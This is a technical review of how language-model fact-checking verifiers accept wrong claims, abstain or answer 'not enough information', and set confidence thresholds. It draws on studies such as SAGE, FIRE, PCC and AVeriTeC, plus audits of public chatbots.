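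GPT-4's 87% in the snowballing test looks very different, but GPT-4 had an easier task. Zhang and colleagues asked it directly whether a detail was true, whereas Tsui's models had to notice the error without being asked and then reach the right answer. Neither study measured how often a reasoning model endorses its own false claims about obscure subjects, which would be the most useful figure for a designer deciding whether to let a verifier rely on memory when search finds nothing.

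### Why gains in mathematics may not carry over to facts

GPT-4 once claimed that 9,677 isn't prime because it equals 13 × 745. That product is 9,685. Checking it requires no outside information, so a model that reasons for longer has a good chance of finding the mistake.

A model can't check the claim "the 2014 repairs to the Aldersby footbridge cost £38,000" by recomputing it. Longer reasoning can help the model recall the figure through related facts, perhaps the contractor or the council's budget for that year, but it can't supply a fact that the model never learned. It can also catch contradictions, such as a claim that the council finished repairing the flood damage before the flood happened, but the £38,000 claim doesn't contradict anything.

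Repeated attempts help less for a similar reason. Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer school mathematics problems nine times and took the most common answer, which raised accuracy from 76.7% to 88.2%. Having copies of the model debate one another reached only 83.0% with the same number of responses. Voting works when the model's errors vary enough that the correct answer is still the most common. If a model learned the figure £38,000 from a misprinted page, it may well repeat that error all nine times.

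The distinction isn't absolute, because a model may know part of a fact or guess differently each time. But it is consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that verification helps more in mathematics and logic, and it is a good reason not to treat progress on mathematics benchmarks as evidence that models can catch their factual errors.

### Whether models are more lenient towards their own claims

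*SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) presents a system that checks answers by searching the web and compares it with verifiers that work without search. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro each answered 300 questions from each of five datasets, then judged their own and one another's answers from memory.

The verifiers accepted many wrong answers. On HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 accepted 86% of its own answers, although only 50% were right. On one question, verifiers without search accepted that Erica Campbell sang the theme song of the television show "Half & Half", but web sources named Melonie Daniels.

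The next table gives f as a percentage for each pairing, averaged over the five datasets. These figures are calculated from the published percentages of answers accepted, answers that were right, and verdicts that matched the reference labels, so they may be off by a few points.

| Verifier | GPT-3.5's wrong answers accepted | GPT-4o mini's wrong answers accepted | Gemini's wrong answers accepted |
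|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75 | 76 | 72 |
| GPT-4o mini | 53 | 67 | 70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40 | 53 | 73 |

In all nine pairings, the verifier accepted between 89% and 94% of right answers (s). When these models checked their own answers, the results were therefore quite close to the made-up values used earlier for a verifier that shares many errors (s = 0.9, f = 0.7). The figure for GPT-3.5's own answers is also close to the roughly 76% for ChatGPT's own biographies in Min and colleagues' test.

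The table only partly supports Badshah and colleagues' conclusion that verifiers without search consistently favour their own answers. Gemini accepted far more of its own wrong answers than of the other models'. But GPT-3.5 accepted all three models' errors about equally often, and GPT-4o mini accepted slightly more of Gemini's errors than of its own.

The strength of the model that wrote the answer also seems to matter. Gemini had the highest share of right answers, and all three verifiers accepted about 70% of its wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues similarly found in 2022 that answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge. A stronger model makes fewer obvious mistakes, so its mistakes are more likely to concern facts that the verifier doesn't know either.

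A high f on a model's own claims doesn't prove self-preference, which means favouring a text because of who wrote it. The verifier may lack the same knowledge that the writer lacked. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have several models write the same false claim in their own words and see whether a verifier accepts its own version more often. Kadavath and colleagues note that language models typically have no explicit way of knowing which text they wrote. Tsui's claim is about whether the conversation marks a text as the user's or the model's, not about who wrote it.

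Whether a model catches an error also depends on where the error came from. In a test by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o checked its own news stories without search and accepted only 29 of 532 false claims. But it often gave no verdict, and the prompts had planted the errors, so they didn't necessarily reflect mistakes in GPT-4o's own knowledge.

### Using a verifier from another company

A verifier from another company can help if its errors differ from the writer's. The shared-error share c, which raises f, can be split into two parts that researchers can measure on questions with known answers:

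c = P(verifier is wrong, given that the writer is wrong) × P(both give the same wrong answer, given that both are wrong).

It matters whether the two models make the same error, because a verifier that has learned a different wrong figure would still reject the writer's claim. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time, compared with 87% in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*.

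Suppose a verifier misses half of the questions that the writer misses, and the ordinary endorsement rate f₀ is 0.2. If the two agree on 87% of their joint errors, c is about 0.44 and f is about 0.55. If they agree on only a third, c is about 0.17 and f is about 0.33. In this example, choosing a less similar model lowers f considerably, but not to zero.

Models from the same developer tend to share errors, which is a good reason to choose a verifier from a different one. Replacing a weak verifier with a strong one from another company adds knowledge and may add independence. But accurate models also tend to share errors, so the best models from different companies may still make many of the same mistakes.

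Badshah and colleagues found that 58% of GPT-3.5's answers were right before any check. Among the answers that GPT-3.5 itself endorsed, 63% were right, compared with 70% of those endorsed by GPT-4o mini and 75% of those endorsed by Gemini. Switching to GPT-4o mini, a better model from the same company, therefore accounted for more than half of the improvement from 63% to 75%. Of Gemini's answers, 62% were right before any check, and about 68% of the endorsed answers were right whichever of the three models checked them.

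Another option is to combine several models. The researchers compared various checks of GPT-4o mini's answers with the majority view of three people. The table gives the agreement as a kappa. AmbigQA is a set of questions that can have more than one right answer.

| Check | AmbigQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict from memory | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Majority of ten verdicts from the same model | 0.52 | 0.49 |
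| Majority of three different models | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| One web search | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Three rounds of search | 0.91 | 0.70 |

The three-model panel of GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B did better than ten verdicts from GPT-4o mini alone, even though Mistral 7B is a small model. A single web search did slightly better than the panel, and the full SAGE system, which summarises what it finds and refines its queries, did much better.

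These results strongly support searching again before relying on more models. But when every search finds nothing, only the methods in the first three rows of the table can be used, and the questions in these datasets cover better-documented subjects than a village repair bill. The models tested are also old. A current model would probably accept fewer wrong answers to the same questions because it knows more of the facts, but that wouldn't show how well it judges claims about facts it never learned.

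SAGE's prompt lets the verifier accept an answer based on its own knowledge if the verifier is confident and the evidence is inconclusive. Badshah and colleagues examined 100 cases in which the system disagreed with the human majority, and attributed 13% of them to the verifier falling back on memory and making up a justification. In one case, the verifier concluded without supporting evidence that Sarah Michelle Gellar had starred in the television show "Roseanne".

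## Whether verifiers answer "unknown" at the right times

A verifier that can answer "unknown" may still abstain when its evidence settles a claim, or give a verdict when its evidence doesn't. Both count as errors in an accuracy score, but the score doesn't show whether the search, the verifier or a later step caused them.

For each of 293 claims, Pavlíček and colleagues recorded what the search found, what the verifier read, what it first answered and what the system finally reported. They took 100 claims from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 (a successor with claims written to mislead automated systems) and 100 from AVeriTeC. The verifier was Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model that could answer "not enough information".

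The researchers checked each claim against a small collection of text and a large one. The small collections held only evidence that the datasets' annotators had selected; the one for FEVER had 46 passages for all the claims. One search of these collections gave the verifier the complete annotated evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, so failed searches can explain very few of its errors there. The large collections held all of Wikipedia, in 20.8 million passages, and archived web pages for the AVeriTeC claims.

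### Abstaining when the evidence is there

Of the 293 claims, 215 had a reference label of "supported" or "refuted". With the small collections, the system answered "not enough information" for 34 of these, and the verifier had the complete evidence for 33 of those 34. The verifier itself abstained on 15 of the 33. On the other 18 it gave a verdict, which the surrounding software overturned.

The verifier fills in a form with its verdict, whether each passage supports or refutes the claim, how confident it is in that reading, and how much of the claim the evidence covers. The software then checks the form against four rules and changes any verdict that fails one of them to "not enough information".

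- **Stance:** a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" needs at least one passage that the verifier marked the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
- **Coverage:** a verdict of "supported" needs the verifier to report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.
- **Conflict:** if passages point in opposite directions, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence", and that verdict needs passages on both sides.
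- **Attribution:** if the claim contains a reporting word such as "said" or "announced", a second call to the model checks whether the passages establish who said what and when.

With the small collections, the rules changed 24 verdicts. The coverage rule never applied.

| Rule | Verdicts changed | Verdict was right | Verdict was wrong, "unknown" was right | Both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
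| Stance | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Attribution | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Conflict | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Pavlíček and colleagues count ten harmful changes, five helpful ones and nine neutral ones, so the system gave five fewer correct answers overall with the rules. On AVeriTeC, the rules lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%, just under the 66% a program would get by always answering "refuted".

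This count somewhat understates the benefit of the rules, because it treats a wrong verdict and a needless abstention as equally bad. In the nine neutral cases, the rules replaced a wrong verdict with an abstention, which is less likely to mislead a reader. Including these cases, the rules withdrew 14 wrong verdicts and 10 right ones. That is a reasonable trade for a designer who thinks a false verdict does more harm than a missing one.

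The attribution rule is harder to defend, since seven of the ten verdicts it withdrew were right. In two of those seven cases, the claim didn't report anyone's words. One of these claims was that 35% of revenue "goes to states", and the software misread "states" as a verb.

The stance rule also caught an odder mistake, in which the verifier's verdict contradicted its own marking of the passage. One FEVER claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The verifier read a sentence saying that the holiday honours exactly that, reasoned that the claim was refuted and marked the passage accordingly, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Five of the 18 overturned verdicts were contradictions of this kind. The rule could only abstain in these cases, although taking the verdict from the passage markings would have given the right answer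 in all five.

When the verifier abstained by itself, it often seemed to want a more explicit statement than the annotators did. It read that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a science-fiction film and declined to conclude that it isn't a horror film. The reference label is "refuted", but the verifier has a point, since a film can be both. Four abstentions on AVeriTeC are less defensible. There the evidence traced the claim to a satirical or fabricated source, and the verifier replied that the passages didn't address the event itself. Professional fact-checkers often refute claims this way, as Glockner and colleagues found, so a verifier that won't accept the method will abstain on many claims that professionals reject. Four more AVeriTeC claims needed a small further step, such as dividing one number by another. (Claude, Anthropic's model, proposed these categories from the verifier's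 explanations, and nobody validated them independently. The split between 15 and 18 comes directly from the saved replies.)

All this makes an "unknown" answer hard to interpret. On AVeriTeC, the system answered "not enough information" for 30 claims, but only six had that reference label and 19 were labeled "refuted", so a reader who took the answer to mean that no evidence existed would usually have been wrong.

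### Ten models with the same evidence

Needless abstention occurs in many models, not just one small one. In a separate test, Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models from eight families identical sets of passages. Each model ended with "not enough information" on 17 to 82 of the 215 claims labelled "supported" or "refuted" (8% to 38%). Of the 476 abstentions across all ten models, the rules caused 85 and the models produced the other 391.

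Larger models didn't do better. Within the Qwen family, the 9-billion-parameter model abstained on 17 of these claims, the 27-billion one on 37 and the 122-billion one on 28. But nobody checked whether the passages in this test contained the complete evidence, so some of the abstentions may have been right. At least seven models abstained on the same 26 claims, which could mean that the evidence was weak, that the labels were doubtful or that the models shared a weakness.

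The 9-billion-parameter model is the same one used in the main experiment, where it ended with 34 such abstentions instead of 17. The ten-model test used an earlier prompt and left out the attribution rule, so the prompt and rules may affect how often a system abstains about as much as the choice of model does.

The rules' effect also varied by model. They changed 114 verdicts in all, half of which had been correct, but the net effect per model ranged from four more correct answers to 15 fewer. The model that lost 15 often reported low coverage alongside its "supported" verdicts, which triggered the coverage rule. A designer who switches to a new verifier should test the rules again, even if the new model is more accurate.

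Some abstentions are unstable. When the researchers repeated the main run with identical inputs and the model's randomness turned off, the verdict changed for 20 of the 293 claims.

### Giving verdicts on related but insufficient pages

The opposite mistake appears in the 65 Wikipedia claims whose reference label is "not enough information". The small collection contained nothing about the subject of 39 of these claims, and for the other 26 it contained sentences that annotators had selected for a closely related claim. The large collection, which held all of Wikipedia, had pages on the claims' subjects but, according to the labels, nothing that settled the claims.

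| What the search could find | Claims | Correct "not enough information" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | 39 | 38 |
| Sentences for a related claim | 26 | 11 |
| All of Wikipedia | 65 | 14 |

With all of Wikipedia available, the verifier correctly abstained on 6 of the 34 FEVER claims that called for it, down from 24, and on 8 of the 31 in FEVER 2.0, down from 25. In 48 of the 51 errors, it answered "supported" or "refuted"; the other three were failed replies. On the 128 claims that Wikipedia did settle, it got 101 right with either collection. Nearly all the lost accuracy on Wikipedia claims therefore came from claims on which it should have abstained.

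The researchers had used all 293 claims while developing the system, but the weakness also appeared on new claims. In a further test against all of Wikipedia, the verifier correctly abstained on only 67 of 238 claims labelled "not enough information".

The Aldersby repair bill shows how this might happen. A search might return a news story saying that the council reopened the footbridge after repairs. That story would confirm nearly everything in the claim except the £38,000, so a verifier could easily mark it as support. The stance rule wouldn't catch this mistake, because it only checks that the verdict agrees with the verifier's own reading of the passage.

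Some of the 48 verdicts may be right. FEVER's annotators could have missed a relevant page among Wikipedia's millions, and Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether the passages justified the extra verdicts. But it would take many missed pages to explain the whole drop. The same problem also appeared in the small collection, where related sentences alone led to 15 errors on 26 claims.

The near-perfect result on the 39 claims whose subjects the collections didn't cover seems to conflict with the test by Yao and colleagues, in which GPT-4o gave a verdict on 65% of claims with empty search results. The conditions differed slightly, because search in the small collections always returned some passages, so the verifier read text about other subjects instead of getting an empty list. If anything, that should have made abstaining harder. In the question-answering test by Chandradevan and colleagues,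 a similar small Qwen model abstained on only 12% to 15% of questions after reading irrelevant passages.

The instructions probably explain much of the difference. Yao and colleagues asked whether a claim was accurate or false, whereas Pavlíček and colleagues offered "not enough information" as a verdict and made the verifier assess each passage. The published counts imply that the rules themselves produced only two of the 49 correct abstentions on Wikipedia claims in the small collections, and that the verifier made the other 47 without them. The two studies also used different models and claims, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the instructions. But an explicit "unknown" option is easy to add, and it seems to work fairly well when the search finds nothing on the subject.

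Letting the system search longer helped only slightly. An agent that chose its own searches abstained correctly on 90 of the 238 new claims, compared with 67 after a single search. But it got fewer of the decidable claims right, and its overall accuracy was 54.2%, compared with 55.7% for the single search. It also used almost nine model calls per claim. The agent gave the verifier complete evidence for fewer claims than the single search did, so the extra abstentions may reflect less complete evidence rather than better judgement.

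### Testing whether the evidence is enough

A verifier needs to tell whether a relevant page is also sufficient. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the text retrieved for a question, or context, as sufficient if and only if it supports some plausible answer. For the question "What country does Ali live in?", "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because he might live in Paris, Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes it sufficient.

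The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so software can apply it without knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so with 93% accuracy on 115 difficult examples that people had labelled. But a planted false page can also count as sufficient under this definition.

Joren and colleagues then compared models with and without sufficient context. The large models of 2024 did well when the context was sufficient but often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining when it wasn't. Retrieved text also made these models abstain less often overall. Smaller models often erred or abstained even with sufficient context.

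| Model | Abstained without retrieved text | Abstained with retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Fewer abstentions are desirable when the text supplies the answers, but often it didn't. On one of the three datasets, the text was insufficient for 55.4% of the questions. The researchers suspect that any text makes a model more confident. Newer models may well have the same tendency, since Claude Opus 5.5 almost never abstained after irrelevant passages in the test by Chandradevan and colleagues.

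Models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Much of this came from memory, and some from partial clues in the text. Some was luck, because a model that guesses on a yes-or-no question is right half the time. Checking a claim is like answering a yes-or-no question, so a verifier is more likely to guess correctly than a model that must produce a name or a date.

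When Joren and colleagues trained models on examples answered with "I don't know", the models often gave more correct answers, but they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

### The uncertain labels in a public competition

Complete fact-checking systems handled uncertainty poorly in a recent competition. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) compared seven teams' systems on 1,000 new real-world claims. The systems had to use open models, run on a single graphics processor and average at most a minute per claim. On claims labelled "not enough evidence", four of the seven systems scored zero and none scored above 0.1 out of 1. The highest score on claims labelled "conflicting evidence or cherry-picking" was 0.06.

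These scores are lower than they would be if only the verdicts counted, because a correct verdict earned credit only if the system had also retrieved at least roughly half of the facts in the annotators' evidence. This requirement lowered every score, and the averages for "supported" and "refuted" were only 0.22 and 0.28. It is also awkward to apply to a claim whose correct label is that the evidence is inadequate. Even so, the averages for the two uncertain labels were 0.03 and 0.02, about a tenth of the others.

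The teams had little reason to do better. Only 4.2% of the claims were labelled "not enough evidence" and 1.7% "conflicting evidence", so a system could ignore both labels, as some teams' systems did, and lose at most six points out of 100. Another team tried to save time by assigning these labels from the similarity between claim and evidence instead of prompting a language model, and scored zero on both.

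A smaller human check avoids the scoring problem. Participants and volunteers read evidence that the systems had retrieved and chose a verdict from that evidence alone. The systems had answered "supported" or "refuted" in about 70% of the cases where people judged the evidence insufficient. They had answered "not enough evidence" in only 2% of the cases people judged supported and 6% of those they judged refuted. The sample was under 200 pieces of evidence, but the imbalance is large.

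These systems were thus much more likely to give a verdict than the system built by Pavlíček and colleagues was with its small collections. That system also shifted towards giving verdicts when the evidence was realistic. It recognised six of the seven AVeriTeC claims labelled "not enough information" when it read the annotators' answers, but only one when it searched archived web pages.

### Public chatbots that decline less often

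People also use chatbots with web search as fact-checkers, and audits suggest that these products have become much less willing to decline to answer. In February 2025, researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the source in its first three results.

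ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, expressed doubt in 15 replies and never declined to answer. Microsoft's Copilot declined more often than it answered, even though none of the publishers had blocked its access. On the same task, then, ChatGPT declined too rarely and Copilot too often. Identifying an article differs from judging a claim, but in both cases the user needs to know when the search has failed.

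NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, runs a test closer to fact-checking. Its analysts ask leading chatbots about false claims in the news and sort the replies into debunks, repetitions of the false claim and non-responses. Non-responses include replies such as "I do not have enough context to make a judgment", according to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares ten chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025. Non-responses fell from 31% to zero, while repetitions of false claims rose from 18% to 35%. The remaining replies were debunks, which must have risen from 51% to 65%. Accuracy on the questions the chatbots answered therefore fell from about 74% to 65%. NewsGuard attributes the change to web search, which gave chatbots material for answers but also exposed them to unreliable pages. Axios' *Popular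 chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) adds that developers had updated their chatbots to respond to more prompts.

The fall in non-responses is probably real, but it may not explain the rise in errors. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported that in July 2025 chatbots failed to respond only 5% of the time and repeated false claims in 20% of replies. Excluding non-responses, about 21% of their answers were wrong, compared with 26% in August 2024. In August 2025 the figure was 35%. The topics in the news change from round to round, which may affect the error rate as much as any change in the chatbots. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time.

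The newsletter writer Pascal summarises similar evidence from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by public broadcasters in 18 countries. According to that summary, the share of news questions that assistants refused to answer fell from 3% in 2024 to nearly zero in 2025.

The most recent audit is more favourable to the chatbots. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard put 30 questions to six chatbots with web access in July 2026, about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. NPR didn't count non-responses separately, and its scoring would probably have treated "I can't tell" as a failure.

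Both audits use only false stories, so they can't test whether a chatbot also rejects true ones. They also score a confident debunk higher than an honest "unknown", even when reliable reporting is scarce and an "unknown" would be most useful.

One search product, Bing, effectively abstained on more than half of NPR's queries by showing no AI summary. Most of the summaries it showed failed to debunk the story. After NPR told Microsoft about the failures, Bing stopped generating summaries for those queries.

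A chatbot can also express doubt too late in its reply to help. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

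## Confidence thresholds for using memory

A verifier can also decide from memory only when it is confident enough, and otherwise search again, abstain or pass the claim to a person. How confident it should be depends on how bad its mistakes are. If a wrong verdict is ten times as bad as a referral to a person, a verdict with a 10% chance of being wrong is as bad on average as a referral, so the verifier should give a verdict only when its chance of error is below 10%. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of rule to work by Chow in 1970 and Elkan in 2001.

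One kind of mistake may be more harmful than the other. Suppose accepting a false claim is 20 times as bad as referring a claim to a person, and rejecting a true claim is five times as bad as a referral. The verifier should then answer "true" only if the claim is more than 95% likely to be true, and "false" only if it is less than 20% likely. When half the claims are true and the verifier shares many of the chatbot's errors, its endorsement raises the probability that a claim is true to only about 56%, so the Aldersby repair bill would go to a person.

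The rule is easy to state, but it needs an accurate probability of error for each verdict.

### Letting the model decide whether to search

At each step of FIRE, a 2024 system by Xie and colleagues, the model receives the claim and any search results so far. The prompt instructs it to return a verdict if it can decide confidently, or else to write one Google query. The first step has no search results, so a verdict given there comes from memory alone. The prompt sets no numerical threshold and doesn't request a probability, so the decision relies on the model's own assessment of its confidence.

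This saves a lot of money. Checking 559 claims from three datasets with GPT-4o mini cost $0.14 for the model and $0.20 for searches using FIRE, compared with $0.43 and $2.93 using SAFE, which runs a fixed number of searches. At the published price per search, $0.20 pays for roughly 190 searches, so FIRE must have judged at least about two thirds of the claims without searching.

The table shows how well GPT-4o identified false claims, as an F1 score.

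| System | FacTool-QA | FELM-WK | BingCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| FIRE | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| FIRE with search turned off | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

Search helped only on FacTool-QA, and Xie and colleagues suggest that the other two datasets mostly contain common knowledge. On a fourth dataset, forcing GPT-4o mini to search at least once nearly doubled the cost of search without improving its F1 score on false claims. For well-documented facts, then, letting a confident model skip the search seems to do little harm to FIRE's results.

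The results are less reassuring for obscure facts. Xie and colleagues removed claims labelled "not supported" from two of their four datasets, which probably excluded many of the claims most like the Aldersby repair bill. Even on the remaining claims, FIRE with GPT-4o accepted 29% of the false ones in FacTool-QA and 46% in FELM-WK, though some FELM-WK labels are wrong. The researchers examined 135 of FIRE's failures and attributed 16 to incorrect facts in the model's memory and another 30 to missing or inaccurate evidence, including cases where the model reasoned wrongly without any evidence.

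The model's confidence also depended on whether it was allowed to write out its reasoning. When the prompt told GPT-4o mini not to, search costs nearly tripled and most of its F1 scores fell slightly. The claims were the same, so the difference must come from the instructions, and a designer can't treat this kind of confidence as the probability that the model is right.

### Measuring certainty and consistency

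Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, replace the model's own sense of confidence with two measurements. The method, PCC for short, first measures how strongly the model favours one verdict, an idea close to P(True):

certainty = |probability of "True" − probability of "False"|.

PCC makes an exception to its formula that can hide uncertainty: it sets certainty to 1 when the model's two most probable tokens express the same verdict. For example, if the model gives "True" 36%, "true" 33% and "False" 31%, the formula would give 0.38, but PCC records 1.

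For the second measurement, the model writes several explanations on the assumption that the claim is true, and several more on the assumption that it is false. Another model estimates how likely each explanation from the first set is to contradict each one from the second. Then

consistency = 1 − average probability of contradiction.

If the claim is "The capital of Australia is Sydney", a model that has learned the right answer should name Canberra under both assumptions, which gives high consistency. The two scores determine PCC's next step.

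| | High consistency | Low consistency |
|---|---|---|
| High certainty | Answer from memory | Search for the point on which the explanations disagree most |
| Low certainty | Ask the model what information is missing, then search for it | Have an agent search repeatedly |

With GPT-4o, PCC identified false claims better than FIRE. Its F1 score was 0.62 to FIRE's 0.58 on SciFact, 0.68 to 0.63 on FELM-WK, and 0.76 to 0.66 on HoVER, whose claims require combining several pieces of evidence. Better searching may explain part of this difference. But PCC also beat FIRE on three datasets when both used FIRE's search module, so the confidence scores probably explain part of it too.

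PCC's scores are still poor estimates of the probability that a verdict is correct. Expected calibration error groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Across five models and three datasets, PCC's calibration error ranged from 13 to 33 percentage points. This was lower than the error for the models' stated confidence in all 15 model-dataset pairs. Consistency alone had a lower error than PCC in nine of them, although Wang and colleagues conclude that combining the scores works best. If a score of 0.9 is 20 points too high, the verdict has a 30% chance of being wrong, three times what the cost rule allows in the first example. Wang and colleagues chose their thresholds from the distribution of scores, and they warn that fixed thresholds may not suit other models or subjects.

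PCC is also particularly weak on claims that search can't settle. A model that has learned nothing about Aldersby may score highly on consistency because its explanations are too vague to contradict each other. A model that has learned the misprinted £38,000 may repeat it under both assumptions and score highly on both measures. The researchers left out SciFact's "not enough information" claims, so the tests provide little evidence about how PCC performs in such cases.

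### Setting thresholds by counting errors

In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues set thresholds more reliably by counting errors on labelled examples. The confidence score then only has to rank verdicts well and needn't be accurate as a probability. In their tests, one language model answers a question and another judges whether the answer is correct.

The score is predictive entropy. If p is the probability that the judge gives to "True",

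entropy = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

With natural logarithms, entropy is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and about 0.10 when p is 0.98 or 0.02, so a lower value means a more confident verdict. The system uses it in three steps:

1. The judge decides from memory. If its entropy is at or below a first threshold, the system accepts the verdict.
2. Otherwise the system searches the web, and the judge decides again with the top three results. If its entropy is at or below a second threshold, the system accepts that verdict.
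3. Otherwise the system abstains.

To choose the thresholds, the researchers run the first two steps on every labelled example. For each pair of thresholds, they count how many verdicts the system would accept and how many of those are wrong. The observed error rate could be low by luck, so they use the Clopper-Pearson bound (1934), an upper limit on the true rate. At the 95% level, this bound is the error rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing so few errors.

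Suppose a pair of thresholds accepts 100 verdicts, five of which are wrong. The upper bound on the error rate is about 10.2%, so the pair fails a 10% target even though the observed error rate is 5%. With four errors, the bound is about 8.9% and the pair passes. Among the pairs that pass, the system uses the one that accepts the most verdicts.

The table shows results for a target of 20%, with Qwen3 14B judging answers from Qwen3 8B. The third column gives the coverage that memory could reach if confidence ranked the verdicts perfectly.

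| Dataset | Accuracy from memory | Best possible coverage from memory | Actual coverage from memory | Coverage with search added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 78% | 98% | 87% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 67% | 84% | 35% | 86% |
| PopQA | 65% | 81% | 15% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | 61% | 76% | 14% | 81% |

The third column follows from a limit in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) on how little a system can abstain. With a perfect ranking, the system could keep every right verdict and add wrong ones until they made up 20% of the total, so

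best possible coverage = accuracy / (1 − target error rate).

On PopQA, memory alone covered 15% of the answers, when a perfect ranking would have allowed 81%. The safety margin in the bound accounts for a little of that gap. From memory, the judge gave correct verdicts on 65% of the answers, but its entropy was a poor guide to which verdicts were correct. A better score can raise coverage, as when the researchers trained an add-on to predict whether Qwen3 8B's verdicts were correct. Coverage on PopQA with search then rose from 0% to 71% at a 5% target.

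A 20% target is also quite loose, since it allows one in five accepted verdicts to be wrong. At the 10% target from the cost example, Qwen3 14B with search covered 89% of PopQA and 78% of TriviaQA, but only 26% of HotpotQA and 5% of Natural Questions. For memory alone, the paper reports results at this target only for Qwen3 8B as judge, which covered 28% of TriviaQA and none of HotpotQA.

Search sometimes makes the judge less confident. With Qwen3 8B as judge, search raised entropy in 14% of cases on PopQA and up to 29% on HotpotQA, often because the results were only partly relevant or disagreed with each other. The second threshold can catch these cases.

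### Trying many thresholds

The Clopper-Pearson bound holds for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the system tries up to a million pairs and keeps the one with the highest coverage. Some pairs may pass by luck. If 20 independent pairs each had a 5% chance of passing wrongly, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. The real risk grows more slowly with the number of pairs, because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same verdicts.

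Badshah and colleagues offer a correction that divides the 5% by the number of pairs. With Qwen3 8B as judge and a 20% target, the correction left coverage at 100% on PopQA but lowered it from 100% to 93% on TriviaQA, from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA, and from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions. The correction is stricter than it needs to be, so the coverage that a valid guarantee allows is somewhere between the corrected and uncorrected figures.

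The paper's main results, including those in the table above, don't use the correction. The average error rate across 100 random splits of the data stayed at or below the target in every set-up. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that at least 95 of the 100 splits met the target, as the guarantee requires. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample for a related method, in which choosing the largest threshold that passes on the labelled data breaks the error target. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) applies the same bound to claims and makes no overall guarantee, because it too tries many thresholds.

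Even with the correction, the guarantee limits the average error rate, whereas the cost rule limits the chance of error in each verdict. Suppose a system accepts 80 verdicts with a 2% chance of error each and 20 with a 40% chance each. The average is 9.6%, which meets a 10% target. But on average eight of those 20 verdicts will be wrong, and if a wrong verdict costs ten times as much as referring the claim to a person, those errors cost as much as 80 referrals. Referring all 20 would cost a quarter of that.

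### When the search comes back empty

The same averaging can hide a high error rate among claims for which search finds nothing. For example, a system might accept 1,000 verdicts, 950 on claims for which search found something and 50 on claims for which it found nothing. If 8% of the first group and 48% of the second are wrong, the overall error rate is 10%, even though the verdicts given after empty searches are barely better than chance.

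Li and colleagues saw a milder version of this in practice. Their system accepts confident verdicts from JEV, an inexpensive judge, and sends the rest to a stronger model. They set a single confidence threshold using 96 labelled pairs of answers, only 32 of which came from JudgeBench, the harder of two benchmarks. The threshold was meant to lower accuracy by at most two points compared with using the stronger model alone. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger model, accuracy on new pairs rose by 0.8 points on the easier benchmark but fell by 4.8 points on JudgeBench.

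Badshah and colleagues' system searches only after the memory verdict has failed the first threshold. If the search finds nothing, falling back on memory would mean accepting a verdict that the system has just rejected as too uncertain. The judge could decide again without search results, but the second threshold was set using examples that mostly had them. And when a memory verdict passes the first threshold, the system never runs the search that might have found nothing.

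The researchers ran one test with the evidence slot empty, using the search prompt and thresholds set for that condition. The table shows coverage with Qwen3 8B as judge and a 20% target.

| What the judge received | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Memory prompt only | 59% | 5% |
| Search prompt with no results | 83% | 57% |
| Memory prompt, then search results if needed | 100% | 74% |

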